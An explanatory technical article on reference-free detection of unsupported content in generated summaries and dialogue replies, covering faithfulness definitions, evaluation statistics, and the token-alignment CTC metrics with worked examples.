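# Detecting unsupported content in generated summaries and dialogue without reference texts

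## What it means for a text to be supported by its source

Hallucination detection is the task of finding content in machine-generated text that has no basis in its source. The source is the document a language model works from, such as a news article it summarises or retrieved web pages it uses to answer a question. For years researchers graded the model's output, whether a summary, an answer or a chat reply, by its similarity to one written by a person. Reference-free metrics compare the output with the source instead, so they work on text for which nobody has written a reference answer, which is nearly everything a deployed system produces.

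A small case shows the distinctions on which these metrics rest. Take this invented news item as the source:

> The Forth Bridge will close to trains on Sunday while engineers inspect its steelwork. Buses will replace the trains, and normal service will resume on Monday morning.

And take this as the output:

> The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, will close to trains on Saturday. The inspection will cost £2 million. Buses will replace the trains.

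"Saturday" contradicts the source. The £2 million figure is not in the source, so a reader cannot use the source to tell whether it is right. The opening date is not in the source either, but it is true, since the real Forth Bridge opened in 1890.

A text is faithful if the given source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. None of the three details is faithful. The opening date is factual, but the cost can't be checked without the budget. A text can also be faithful and false. If the newspaper printed the wrong day, a summary that repeats "Sunday" is still faithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a correct but unfaithful answer, in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998.

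Researchers disagree about whether a true addition like the opening date should count as an error at all. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, were willing to accept such additions where they make a better summary, on the ground that good human summarisers also draw on what they know. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools 11 human-labelled datasets, takes the strict line. Its argument is that truth about the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever is judging, whereas support by a given text is a better-defined question. (It exempts opinions and small talk, which make no factual claim to check.)

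The strict definition also has a practical advantage for automatic detection. A program that compares only the source and the output cannot distinguish the 1890 from the £2 million, because neither appears in the source. True additions were also uncommon when Maynez and colleagues counted them. Of the summaries from their best system, 73.1% contained unsupported content. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and web search unanimously judged only 7.8% of all its summaries to be true despite containing such content. Today's models contain far more factual knowledge than those 2020 models, so the share of true additions has probably risen.

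### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span (one or more consecutive words) that the document does not support. Paraphrases of the document and anything a reader could infer from it count as supported. They divide the errors into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain.

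Their example is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not describe him as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system's summary referred to "Nigel Goldsmith". That error is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

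*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) defines the two types more crisply, in the wording most people now cite: intrinsic errors contradict the source, and extrinsic errors can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. Under both definitions, "Saturday" in the bridge example is intrinsic, and the cost and the opening date are extrinsic. The definitions are not quite equivalent, though. Nothing in the article rules out that Khan was once mayor, so a strict reader of the later definition would call that error extrinsic.

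Some later papers use the words differently, and this causes real confusion:

- Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, a detector that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as supported or not, call errors intrinsic when they arise from the model's own knowledge and extrinsic when the answer is not grounded in the context. "Saturday" becomes extrinsic, the reverse of the older usage, although they cite Ji and colleagues for the distinction.
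- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use intrinsic for anything inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic for inconsistency with the training data. The opening date moves from extrinsic to intrinsic.
- *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts as extrinsic what neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. Any encyclopedia would clear the opening date.

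In what follows, intrinsic means contradicting the source and extrinsic means not verifiable from it.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed in the same way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation, to its present loose sense of any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher working on general question answering might not.

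They propose that every evaluation state what it treats as true and which authority takes precedence in a conflict. For a summary, the source is the only authority. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination only if one of its claims is judged false, but a claim can also be judged unknown. Whether the £2 million is an error therefore depends on how the evaluation treats claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Most work on faithfulness counts them as errors.

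Few papers state such choices explicitly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the share of papers that define "hallucination" has fallen steadily since 2021. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that differences in results across benchmarks therefore partly reflect differences in definitions.

### Why likeness to a human summary is a poor test

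The older way to score a summary is to measure its overlap with a reference summary that a person wrote of the same document. The standard tool is Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Suppose the human reference for the bridge story is "The Forth Bridge shuts to trains on Sunday". The output "The Forth Bridge shuts to trains on Saturday" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.88. The output "Sunday inspection halts rail services across the Forth", which the source fully supports, shares three of its eight words and gets 0.38.

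Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to fix the trouble with paraphrase. They run both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector reflecting its meaning in context. Each token is then paired with the token in the other text whose vector points most nearly the same way, and the score averages those similarities. Over the tokens of the output this gives a precision:

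$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{1 \le i \le n}\;\cos(\mathbf{o}_j, \mathbf{r}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_1$ to $\mathbf{o}_m$ are the vectors of the output's tokens, $\mathbf{r}_1$ to $\mathbf{r}_n$ are the vectors of the reference's tokens, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Averaging over the reference's tokens instead gives a recall, and the harmonic mean of the two is the usual BERTScore. "Consumers prefer imported cars" now gets credit for matching "people like foreign cars". But "Saturday" and "Sunday" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors, so the wrong day still lowers the score only slightly.

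Even with a better similarity measure, the reference would be the wrong thing to compare with, because two faithful summaries of one article can pick different facts, and the reference may itself be unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues worked with XSum, a dataset of BBC articles that uses each article's introductory sentence, written by the journalist, as its reference summary. These sentences often include details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. When three annotators checked 500 of them against the articles, 76.9% contained at least one word that all three marked as unsupported, about the same rate as for the machine summaries.

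References in other datasets also contain unsupported content, though XSum is an extreme case. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes a reference from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written bullet points, that ends by inviting the reader to click for more Manchester United news. Experts gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency, the degree to which a summary contains only information from its source. An output that agrees with such a reference gets a higher ROUGE score even when both share the same unsupported content, a case that Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*.

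Fabbri and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,600 CNN/DailyMail summaries, produced by 16 systems for the same 100 articles. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between ROUGE-1 and the consistency ratings, even with 11 reference summaries per article. The figure is dated, but it explains why the field began comparing summaries with their source instead.

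Maynez and colleagues note that comparison with the source is easy to game, because copying the first sentence of any document gives a perfectly faithful result, even if it is a poor summary. A faithfulness score therefore has to be used alongside some other measure of quality.

### Units of checking

A checker can pass judgement on the whole output or on some smaller part of it.

Judged as a whole, the bridge summary is unfaithful. That verdict is enough to block the summary or send it to an editor, but it doesn't show what needs fixing. When each sentence is judged separately, the first two fail and the third passes. The whole first sentence fails even though part of it, that the bridge will close to trains, is correct.

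Claim-level checking first breaks the text into separate factual statements. The bridge summary might yield six:

- The bridge opened in 1890.
- It will close to trains.
- The closure is on Saturday.
- There will be an inspection.
- The inspection will cost £2 million.
- Buses will replace the trains.

The source supports three of the six claims. If the program that splits the summary into claims merges the second and third into "the bridge will close to trains on Saturday", the score drops to two out of five, even though the summary hasn't changed.

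Span-level checking marks the unsupported words in the text, such as "which opened in 1890", "Saturday" or "£2 million". This is the most useful form for a person correcting the text, but the span boundaries are partly arbitrary. Marking "will cost £2 million" would be as reasonable as marking "£2 million", and annotators often choose differently. Token-level checking scores every token, and these scores can be combined into coarser verdicts. For example, Kovács and Recski join neighbouring tokens into a span when their probability of error exceeds 0.5.

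In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that scores based on different units of text are not directly comparable. In their example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by running it on outputs that people have already judged and measuring how well its scores agree with those judgments. Several statistics are common, and they measure different things.

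Pearson correlation suits graded human ratings. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For example, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 against metric scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give exactly 1. The result can depend heavily on whether the numbers describe individual summaries or whole systems. The 0.18 for ROUGE-1 compares individual summaries, but when Deng and colleagues compared the 16 systems on the same data, the correlation was 0.66. A metric can therefore rank systems fairly well and still be nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a particular summary, which is why *TRUE* abandoned system-level correlation.

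Precision and recall apply when the detector makes a yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the errors that it flags. If 20 of 100 summaries contain errors and a detector flags 25 summaries, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. In *TRUE*'s version of the XSum data from Maynez and colleagues, only 10.2% of the summaries count as consistent, so a detector that flags every summary gets an F1 of 0.95. On the *SummEval* data, where 81.6% are consistent, the same detector gets 0.31. F1 also depends on the unit being scored. On RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which people marked the unsupported spans, the larger model of Kovács and Recski reaches an F1 of 79% at deciding whether an output contains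 any error and 59% at finding the unsupported characters.

Most metrics produce a score, and the user must choose a threshold above which an output is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a metric without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of faithful outputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked unfaithful output has a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two unfaithful outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two faithful ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A user still needs a threshold to flag outputs, and a high AUROC doesn't ensure a good one. With a threshold of 0.95, this detector would flag nothing, but its AUROC would still be 0.75. *Schroedinger's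 Threshold* (2024) examines this gap between AUROC and accuracy.

Average precision also uses the ranking but focuses on the errors. It is the mean of the precision values measured at each unfaithful output, going down the list from most to least suspicious. In the four-output example, the errors rank first and third, so average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, about 0.83. Unlike AUROC's, its chance level depends on the data and is roughly the share of errors, which is about 0.90 for the XSum summaries and 0.18 for *SummEval*. An average precision of 0.6 would therefore be worse than guessing on the XSum summaries but respectable on *SummEval*.

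## Scoring each word of a summary against the document

Someone checking the bridge summary by hand would compare it with the article and stop at "1890", "Saturday" and "£2 million". Word-level metrics automate this check by scoring how well the source supports each token, then combining the scores into one grade for the summary.

*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as predicting, for each token, whether the input supports it, without using a reference. This resembles word-level quality estimation in machine translation, which labels each translated word as OK or bad. A year later, Deng and colleagues built a family of metrics on such token scores, called CTC after the initials of their paper's title. Newer metrics clearly outperform CTC on the same data, but CTC is simple enough to analyze part by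 part, and researchers still disagree about its main design choice, averaging the token scores.

### The alignment vector

CTC rests on one definition. Take a text **a** with N tokens and a second text **b**. The alignment from **a** to **b** is a list of N numbers,

$$\operatorname{align}(\mathbf{a}\to\mathbf{b}) = \langle \alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots, \alpha_N \rangle$$

Each alignment score $\alpha_n$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the confidence that **b** supports the information in the n-th token of **a**. For a summary $\mathbf{y}$ of a document $\mathbf{x}$, consistency is the mean of the scores in $\operatorname{align}(\mathbf{y}\to\mathbf{x})$:

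$$\text{consistency}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n$$

Suppose the five words of "Buses will replace the trains" score 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96 against the bridge article, giving a consistency of 0.97. If "Ferries" replaces "Buses" and scores 0.10, the consistency falls to 0.79.

The direction of comparison matters. Every word of the summary "Buses will replace the trains" has support in the article, but most of the article's words have no counterpart in the summary, which doesn't mention the bridge, Sunday or the steelwork. Scoring the article's words against the summary therefore measures how much the summary leaves out, and summaries are supposed to omit some of the article.

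Deng and colleagues sort text-generation tasks by how much of the source the output should keep and whether it may add anything. In compression, which includes summarisation, the output should contain only material from the source but need not contain all of it, so faithfulness depends only on checking the output against the source. In transduction, such as rewriting a text in another style, the output should keep everything and add nothing, so CTC also checks the source against the output and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. Using both directions helped only slightly in the paper's test on 8,784 rewritten Yelp reviews. With embedding matching, the simplest way of computing the scores, the correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for both directions together, against 0.50 and 0.51 for the single directions. In creation, such as dialogue, the output may add new content, and CTC sums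 the word scores instead of averaging them.

CTC also has a relevance metric for summaries, which multiplies the consistency score by the mean alignment from a reference summary to the output. It is the only CTC metric that needs a reference.

A summary can be wrong because it omits a word, even if every word it contains appears in the source. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a source that says "this is not a book" and an output that says "this is a book". By convention, they mark "this is" as the hallucinated span. A human annotator can follow that rule, but a program that looks up each word separately in the source will miss the error.

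### Three ways to estimate the scores

Deng and colleagues tried three ways of computing alignment.

Embedding matching needs no training. It scores each output token by the cosine similarity between its vector and the nearest vector in the source. The mean of these scores is BERTScore precision with the source in place of the reference. The method also shares BERTScore's weakness of giving high scores to wrong words that are closely related to the right ones, such as "Saturday" when the article contains "Sunday".

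The method also takes little account of how words combine. "Engineers will replace the trains while buses inspect the steelwork" is nonsense, yet every word occurs in the bridge article. The vectors depend on context, so the scores would not all be 1, but the method doesn't require the matched words to come from the same sentence or to be related in the same way.

The second estimator is a token classifier. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label each token of the output as supported or unsupported by the source. The probability of "supported" is the alignment score. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, the classifier uses the surrounding text as well as the word to choose each label, so it can in principle learn that engineers inspect buses and not the reverse. It needs many labelled examples to learn this.

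The third estimator is a regressor that predicts the mean token score without scoring each token. If 5 of the 20 words in a training example are unsupported, the regressor learns to output 0.75. This is enough to rank summaries, but it loses the main advantage of word-level scoring, which is showing which words are unsupported.

No estimator is best for every pair of texts. When Deng and colleagues computed relevance on the SummEval data, embedding matching reached a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.44 for the classifier and 0.41 for the regressor. They attribute this to length. A summary and a reference carry similar amounts of information, so it makes sense to pair their tokens one to one, whereas a single word of a summary may condense a whole paragraph of the article.

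### Manufactured errors as training data

The datasets these papers used contain at most a few thousand summaries in which people have marked the unsupported words, too few to train a classifier easily. Zhou and colleagues therefore created training examples with artificial errors. They remove some words from a correct target sentence and give the damaged sentence to BART, a language model trained to repair corrupted text. BART isn't given the source, so it fills the gaps with whatever makes a fluent sentence. A program then computes the edit distance between the new sentence and the original, and labels every word that BART substituted or inserted as hallucinated.

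Deng and colleagues adapted the recipe. For summaries it runs as follows, with invented sentences from the bridge article:

1. TextRank, an older summarisation program, extracts whole sentences from the document, such as "Buses will replace the trains, and normal service will resume on Monday morning." Because they are copies, the document supports all of them.
2. A paraphrasing model writes ten versions, and the procedure keeps the one with the largest edit distance from the original: "Instead of trains there will be buses, with the usual service back on Monday morning."
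3. A parser breaks the paraphrase into its grammatical phrases, and the procedure blanks out some of them at random, here "on Monday morning".
4. BART fills the blank without access to the document: "by the end of March".
5. The refilled words get the label "unsupported" and all the others "supported".

Without the paraphrase in the second step, the classifier would train on verbatim copies and could do well just by checking whether each word appears in the article.

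The labels cost nothing, but they aren't always right. BART may happen to restore "on Monday morning", in which case correct words get the label "unsupported". The paraphraser may change the meaning, in which case wrong words get the label "supported". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their edit-distance labels have errors too, and found them good enough to train on. A bigger limitation, in my opinion one that better labelling would not remove, would be

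 the narrow range of errors that the recipe produces. A model that writes without the source mostly adds material from outside it, which makes an extrinsic error. It will rarely swap the roles of two people who both appear in the article, as a real summariser may.

The two papers differ on whether it is better to build training data from reference summaries or from extracted sentences. Deng and colleagues avoided references because so many contain unsupported content. On XSum, a classifier trained on references reached a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, compared with 0.32 for one trained on extracted sentences. But on one summariser's XSum outputs, Zhou and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.62 with training data built from references and 0.44 with data built from extracted summaries. They suggest that extracted sentences look too little like the free rewording in the test summaries.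 Deng and colleagues paraphrased their extracted sentences first, which may have helped.

The papers' results also differ partly because they use different statistics. The drop in F1 came almost entirely from recall, which fell from 67% to 36%, while precision fell only from 57% to 54%. The detector trained on extracted text flagged fewer words, which lowers F1 sharply when nearly half the words are unsupported. A correlation doesn't depend on the cut-off for flagging a word. The gap between 0.28 and 0.32 is also small for a test on some 235 summaries, so neither paper's result is conclusive.

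The same caution applies to the main results of Zhou and colleagues. They tested their detector on the summaries in which Maynez and colleagues had people mark unsupported spans, using the majority label for each word. The table compares the detector with a simple rule that flags any word with no synonym in the article. The last column gives the F1 of flagging every word, calculated from the share of unsupported words.

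| Summariser | Unsupported words | Detector F1 | Synonym rule F1 | Flag everything F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 46% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| TConvS2S | 53% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| TranS2S | 47% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BERTS2S | 38% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The detector beat the synonym rule on all four summarisers, but it only roughly matched flagging every word on two of them and did worse on the other two. It still did better than chance on PtGen's summaries, where 57% of its flags were right, compared with 46% for flags placed at random. Its weak results were partly due to article length. The RoBERTa model accepted at most 512 tokens, so the procedure cut an average of 158 from each article, and any word supported only by the missing text would look invented.

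Results on translation were much clearer. Annotators marked 18% of the words in one Chinese-to-English system's output as hallucinated. The detector reached an F1 of 0.66 on this output, compared with 0.31 for flagging every word.

Token-level detection still takes this basic form. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as giving each token a score between 0 and 1 and flagging tokens based on a threshold.

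### One invented phrase in an average

Deng and colleagues print the token scores for an XSum article about Spencer Wilding, an actor from Rhyl who wore the Darth Vader costume in the film *Rogue One*. He was guest of honour at a special screening in a Denbighshire seaside town. BART's one-sentence summary moves the honour to the London Film Festival, which the article never mentions. These are the classifier's scores, with the summary cut into phrases:

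| Words | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A Welsh actor | 0.94, 0.79, 0.98 | 0.90 |
| who plays Darth Vader in | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 |
| the latest Star Wars film | 0.84, 0.69, 0.80, 0.84, 0.92 | 0.82 |
| has been honoured at | 0.97, 0.91, 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90 |
| the London Film Festival | 0.56, 0.47, 0.56, 0.63 | 0.56 |

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected the human rating for *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, to test QAGS, a metric that works by asking questions. Three annotators judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article, and the majority decided. This summary got 0, the lowest possible rating.

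The classifier locates the error correctly, giving "London" the lowest score of the 21 words and its three neighbours the next lowest. (The paper also counts "Welsh" as a word that doesn't follow directly from the article, though a reader could infer it because Rhyl is in Wales.) But the mean of the 21 scores is 0.84. If the four words of the festival's name had scored 0.95 each, the mean would have been 0.91, so an error that makes the whole sentence false lowers the summary's score by about 0.07.

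The arithmetic is general. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are unsupported and score $b$, and the rest score $g$, then

$$\text{mean} = g - \frac{k}{n}(g - b)$$

A much more confident classifier might give 0.95 to supported words and 0.05 to invented ones. A four-word invention would then lower the average score of a 21-word summary to 0.78, but that of a 60-word summary only to 0.89, because the same falsehood has less effect on the average in a longer text. A completely faithful summary whose words average 0.85 would rank below the 60-word one. ROUGE has the same weakness, which is why the wrong day lowered the bridge summary's score so little.

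One alternative is to score a summary by its lowest-scoring word, which gives the Vader summary 0.47. Another is to flag every word below a threshold. A threshold of 0.65 flags exactly "the London Film Festival". Lowering it to 0.5 flags only "London", and raising it to 0.7 also flags "latest". The 0.65 threshold works well here because it was easy to choose once we knew which words were unsupported.

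The minimum can also mislead, because it can rank a meaningless summary above one that gets most of its facts right. In a second example, Deng and colleagues scored a "summary" consisting of the word "the" repeated fifteen times. Its mean is 0.57, well below the Vader summary's 0.84, but its minimum is 0.48, slightly above the Vader summary's 0.47.

The minimum is also sensitive to noise, which makes it too harsh on long summaries, while the mean is too lenient on them. Suppose a classifier has an independent 2% chance of scoring each supported word below 0.5. A faithful 21-word summary then has a 35% chance of containing at least one such word, and a faithful 60-word summary has a 70% chance.

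A compromise is to average only the most suspicious tokens. HaMI, a detector that reads a model's internal states, averages the top 10%. For CTC, this would mean averaging the two lowest scores among the Vader summary's 21 words, which gives 0.52. The two lowest scores among the fifteen repetitions average 0.49, so the order is correct, but by only 0.03.

Results from recent experiments are mixed. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) describes a detector that uses the highest suspicion score of any token, equivalent to CTC's minimum, so one bad token is enough to flag an answer. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compared averaging with taking maximums in detectors that read a model's internal states without a source text to check against. Taking maximums did better in all twelve combinations of model and short-answer dataset,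 by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points for the four datasets. The gap was much wider on long answers from one model, at 0.85 against 0.73.

However, their method takes the maximum of each learned feature across the tokens, not the maximum of the final token scores. Taking the maximum seems to require good features, since averaging did better in nine of the twelve cases when they used the raw internal states instead.

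Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, come closer to CTC's situation. They score each token of a medical summary by how strongly the model's attention concentrates on a single source sentence, then score each output sentence by the mean or minimum of its token scores. With one model, the mean reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the minimum 0.75. With the other, they reached 0.52 and 0.45, so the minimum did worse than guessing. This setup favours the mean, because attention is a noisy signal and dilution matters less in text as short as a single sentence.

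Human ratings can also favour a metric that averages, when the ratings are themselves averages. For summaries with several sentences, Wang and colleagues averaged the sentence verdicts, so a summary with one false sentence out of three gets 0.67. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines whether people give such partial credit when they grade a whole summary at once.

### Results on news summaries

Deng and colleagues tested consistency on the 1,600 summaries in SummEval and on the QAGS annotations. They report that QAGS covers 239 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 235 XSum summaries, while Wang and colleagues report 235 and 239, respectively. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings for individual summaries. FactCC, included for comparison, is a classifier that judges whole sentences.

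| Metric | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactCC | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 | – |
| CTC embedding matching, BERT | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| CTC embedding matching, RoBERTa | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| CTC classifier, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| CTC classifier, trained on XSum | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
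| CTC regressor, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| CTC regressor, trained on XSum | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

On the CNN/DailyMail half of QAGS, all the CTC variants beat the older metrics, and untrained embedding matching does nearly as well as the trained classifier. On XSum, embedding matching falls from 0.61 to 0.14 with BERT and 0.05 with RoBERTa.

Deng and colleagues blame the abstractive style of XSum summaries, which reword the article instead of copying from it. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail copy a good deal. A copied word has a near-identical vector in the source and scores close to 1, so a lower score is a sign that the system has stopped copying, which is when errors tend to occur. In an XSum summary, almost every word departs from the article's phrasing, so faithful paraphrases and inventions both get middling scores and can't be told apart by them.

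If that explanation is right, embedding matching was partly measuring copying. Similarly, Fabbri and colleagues found in SummEval that overlap metrics correlated unexpectedly strongly with consistency, and suspected this was because most of the summarisers reworded so little. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) extends the concern to reference-free metrics generally. It finds evidence that such metrics may rely on word overlap, length and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is), and that they often misrank the better abstractive systems. A metric designed to avoid these shortcuts made fewer such mistakes.

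The classifier does better on XSum, but 0.32 is a weak correlation. With 235 summaries, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.43, which includes FactCC's 0.30. Because both metrics scored the same summaries, a direct comparison would be somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, but the table gives little reason to prefer either metric on XSum. The classifier's lead over FactCC on CNN/DailyMail is much more convincing.

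The human ratings limit what any metric could achieve here. Agreement between annotators was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and only 0.34 for XSum, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues also restored each XSum article's introductory sentence before showing the article to annotators, because summaries kept including details, such as first names, that appear only in that sentence. The XSum ratings therefore apply to a slightly easier task than summarising the article without that sentence.

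Deng and colleagues also tested whether more accurate token scores make a better metric. They saved the classifier at several points during training and measured each version's accuracy against the human word labels from Maynez and colleagues. The more accurate versions produced consistency scores that correlated better with the human ratings. Fine-tuning on some of those word labels improved both the accuracy and the correlation further, which suggests that training on manufactured errors had limited the classifier.

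CTC did worse on dialogue than on news. In *ED-FAITH*, Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022) tested it on summaries of chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. CTC reached 0.12, less than half of ROUGE-2's 0.26. Retraining it on conversations lowered its score to 0.06 with Reddit threads and 0.03 with sentences extracted from SAMSum chats. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the source, rose from 0.18 to 0.33 after training on SAMSum. Huang and colleagues suspect that CTC's way of producing errors is poorly suited to dialogue. A line lifted from a chat, such as "ok see you there", doesn't resemble a summary of it. On XSum news summaries, though, CTC beat the other metrics they compared, scoring 0.31 against 0.19 for the next best.

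Later methods overtook the CTC classifier trained on XSum, which had reached Spearman correlations of 0.31 on the XSum half of QAGS and 0.54 on the CNN/DailyMail half. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) reports 0.57 and 0.72 for a model of 355 million parameters. G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to grade the summary, scored 0.54 and 0.69.

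## Scoring dialogue replies against a knowledge text

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they were going to take the train over the Forth Bridge on Sunday. The chatbot has the news item about the closure as its knowledge text and answers, "Oh no, what a shame! Buses will replace the trains, though. Were you going anywhere nice?" Only the middle sentence makes a claim that the news item could support. The sympathy and the question aren't errors, but both would lower an average of word scores.

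A metric for dialogue has to accept opinions, questions and small talk but still flag invented facts. A chat reply made up only of facts from the knowledge text can be dull or even rude. Summaries rarely raise this problem, because nearly everything in them is supposed to come from the document.

### Adding up the word scores

The two CTC metrics for dialogue sum the word scores. Deng and colleagues define them for a reply $\mathbf{y}$, given the conversation so far, $\mathbf{x}$, and a knowledge text, $\mathbf{c}$:

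$$\text{groundedness}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{c}) = \operatorname{sum}\big(\operatorname{align}(\mathbf{y}\to\mathbf{c})\big)$$

$$\text{engagingness}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c}) = \operatorname{sum}\big(\operatorname{align}(\mathbf{y}\to[\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c}])\big)$$

Groundedness measures how much of a reply draws on the knowledge text. Engagingness compares the reply with both the history and the knowledge text, so picking up on what the other person said also raises the score. Both leave out function words such as "the" and "will". The argument for using a sum is that a reply may add new material, so the score should reflect the amount of supported information rather than its share of the words. A question such as "Were you going anywhere nice?" adds little to the total but doesn't reduce it.

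The three estimators used for summaries also score dialogue replies, with the classifier and the regressor retrained on dialogue. For groundedness, the supported training examples start as random sentences from the knowledge text. For engagingness, they start as replies written by people, which are treated as fully supported by the history and the knowledge. That assumption looks doubtful, because people chatting about a topic add a good deal of their own material.

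To test the metrics, Deng and colleagues used ratings that Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi had collected in 2020 for two sets of conversations. The knowledge text is a few statements about the character a speaker is playing in PersonaChat, and a set of facts about the topic in TopicalChat. People rated 300 PersonaChat replies and 360 TopicalChat replies for whether each "uses knowledge" and how interesting it is. The table gives Pearson correlations for individual replies, using the groundedness formula for "uses knowledge" and the engagingness formula for "interesting". USR is an earlier reference-free dialogue metric.

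| Metric | PersonaChat, uses knowledge | TopicalChat, uses knowledge | PersonaChat, interesting | TopicalChat, interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| USR | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| CTC embedding matching, BERT | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| CTC classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CTC regressor, trained on TopicalChat | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

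The regressor is clearly the best at predicting use of knowledge, while the classifier barely beats counting words on TopicalChat.

Word count is a surprisingly strong baseline. Deng and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to CTC with every alignment score set to 1. It does even better at comparing whole systems. Across the six TopicalChat systems, average length correlates at 0.99 with the "uses knowledge" ratings, compared with 0.97 for the best regressor. Six systems are too few for that difference to be meaningful, but a ranking of chatbots by groundedness could mostly reflect how much they write.

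### What the sum measures

Deng and colleagues compared summing with averaging for scoring engagingness. On PersonaChat, averaging gave correlations of 0.15 for embedding matching, 0.18 for the classifier and −0.05 for the regressor. Summing raised these to 0.50, 0.53 and 0.53. On TopicalChat, summing raised the correlations from 0.32, 0.32 and −0.02 to 0.49, 0.52 and 0.47.

The authors take this as evidence that dialogue metrics should measure volume. But a sum is the average multiplied by the number of words, so switching to sums also brings length into the metric, and length alone beats every average. Much of the gain probably comes from people finding longer replies more interesting, though not all of it does, since the sums also beat the word count.

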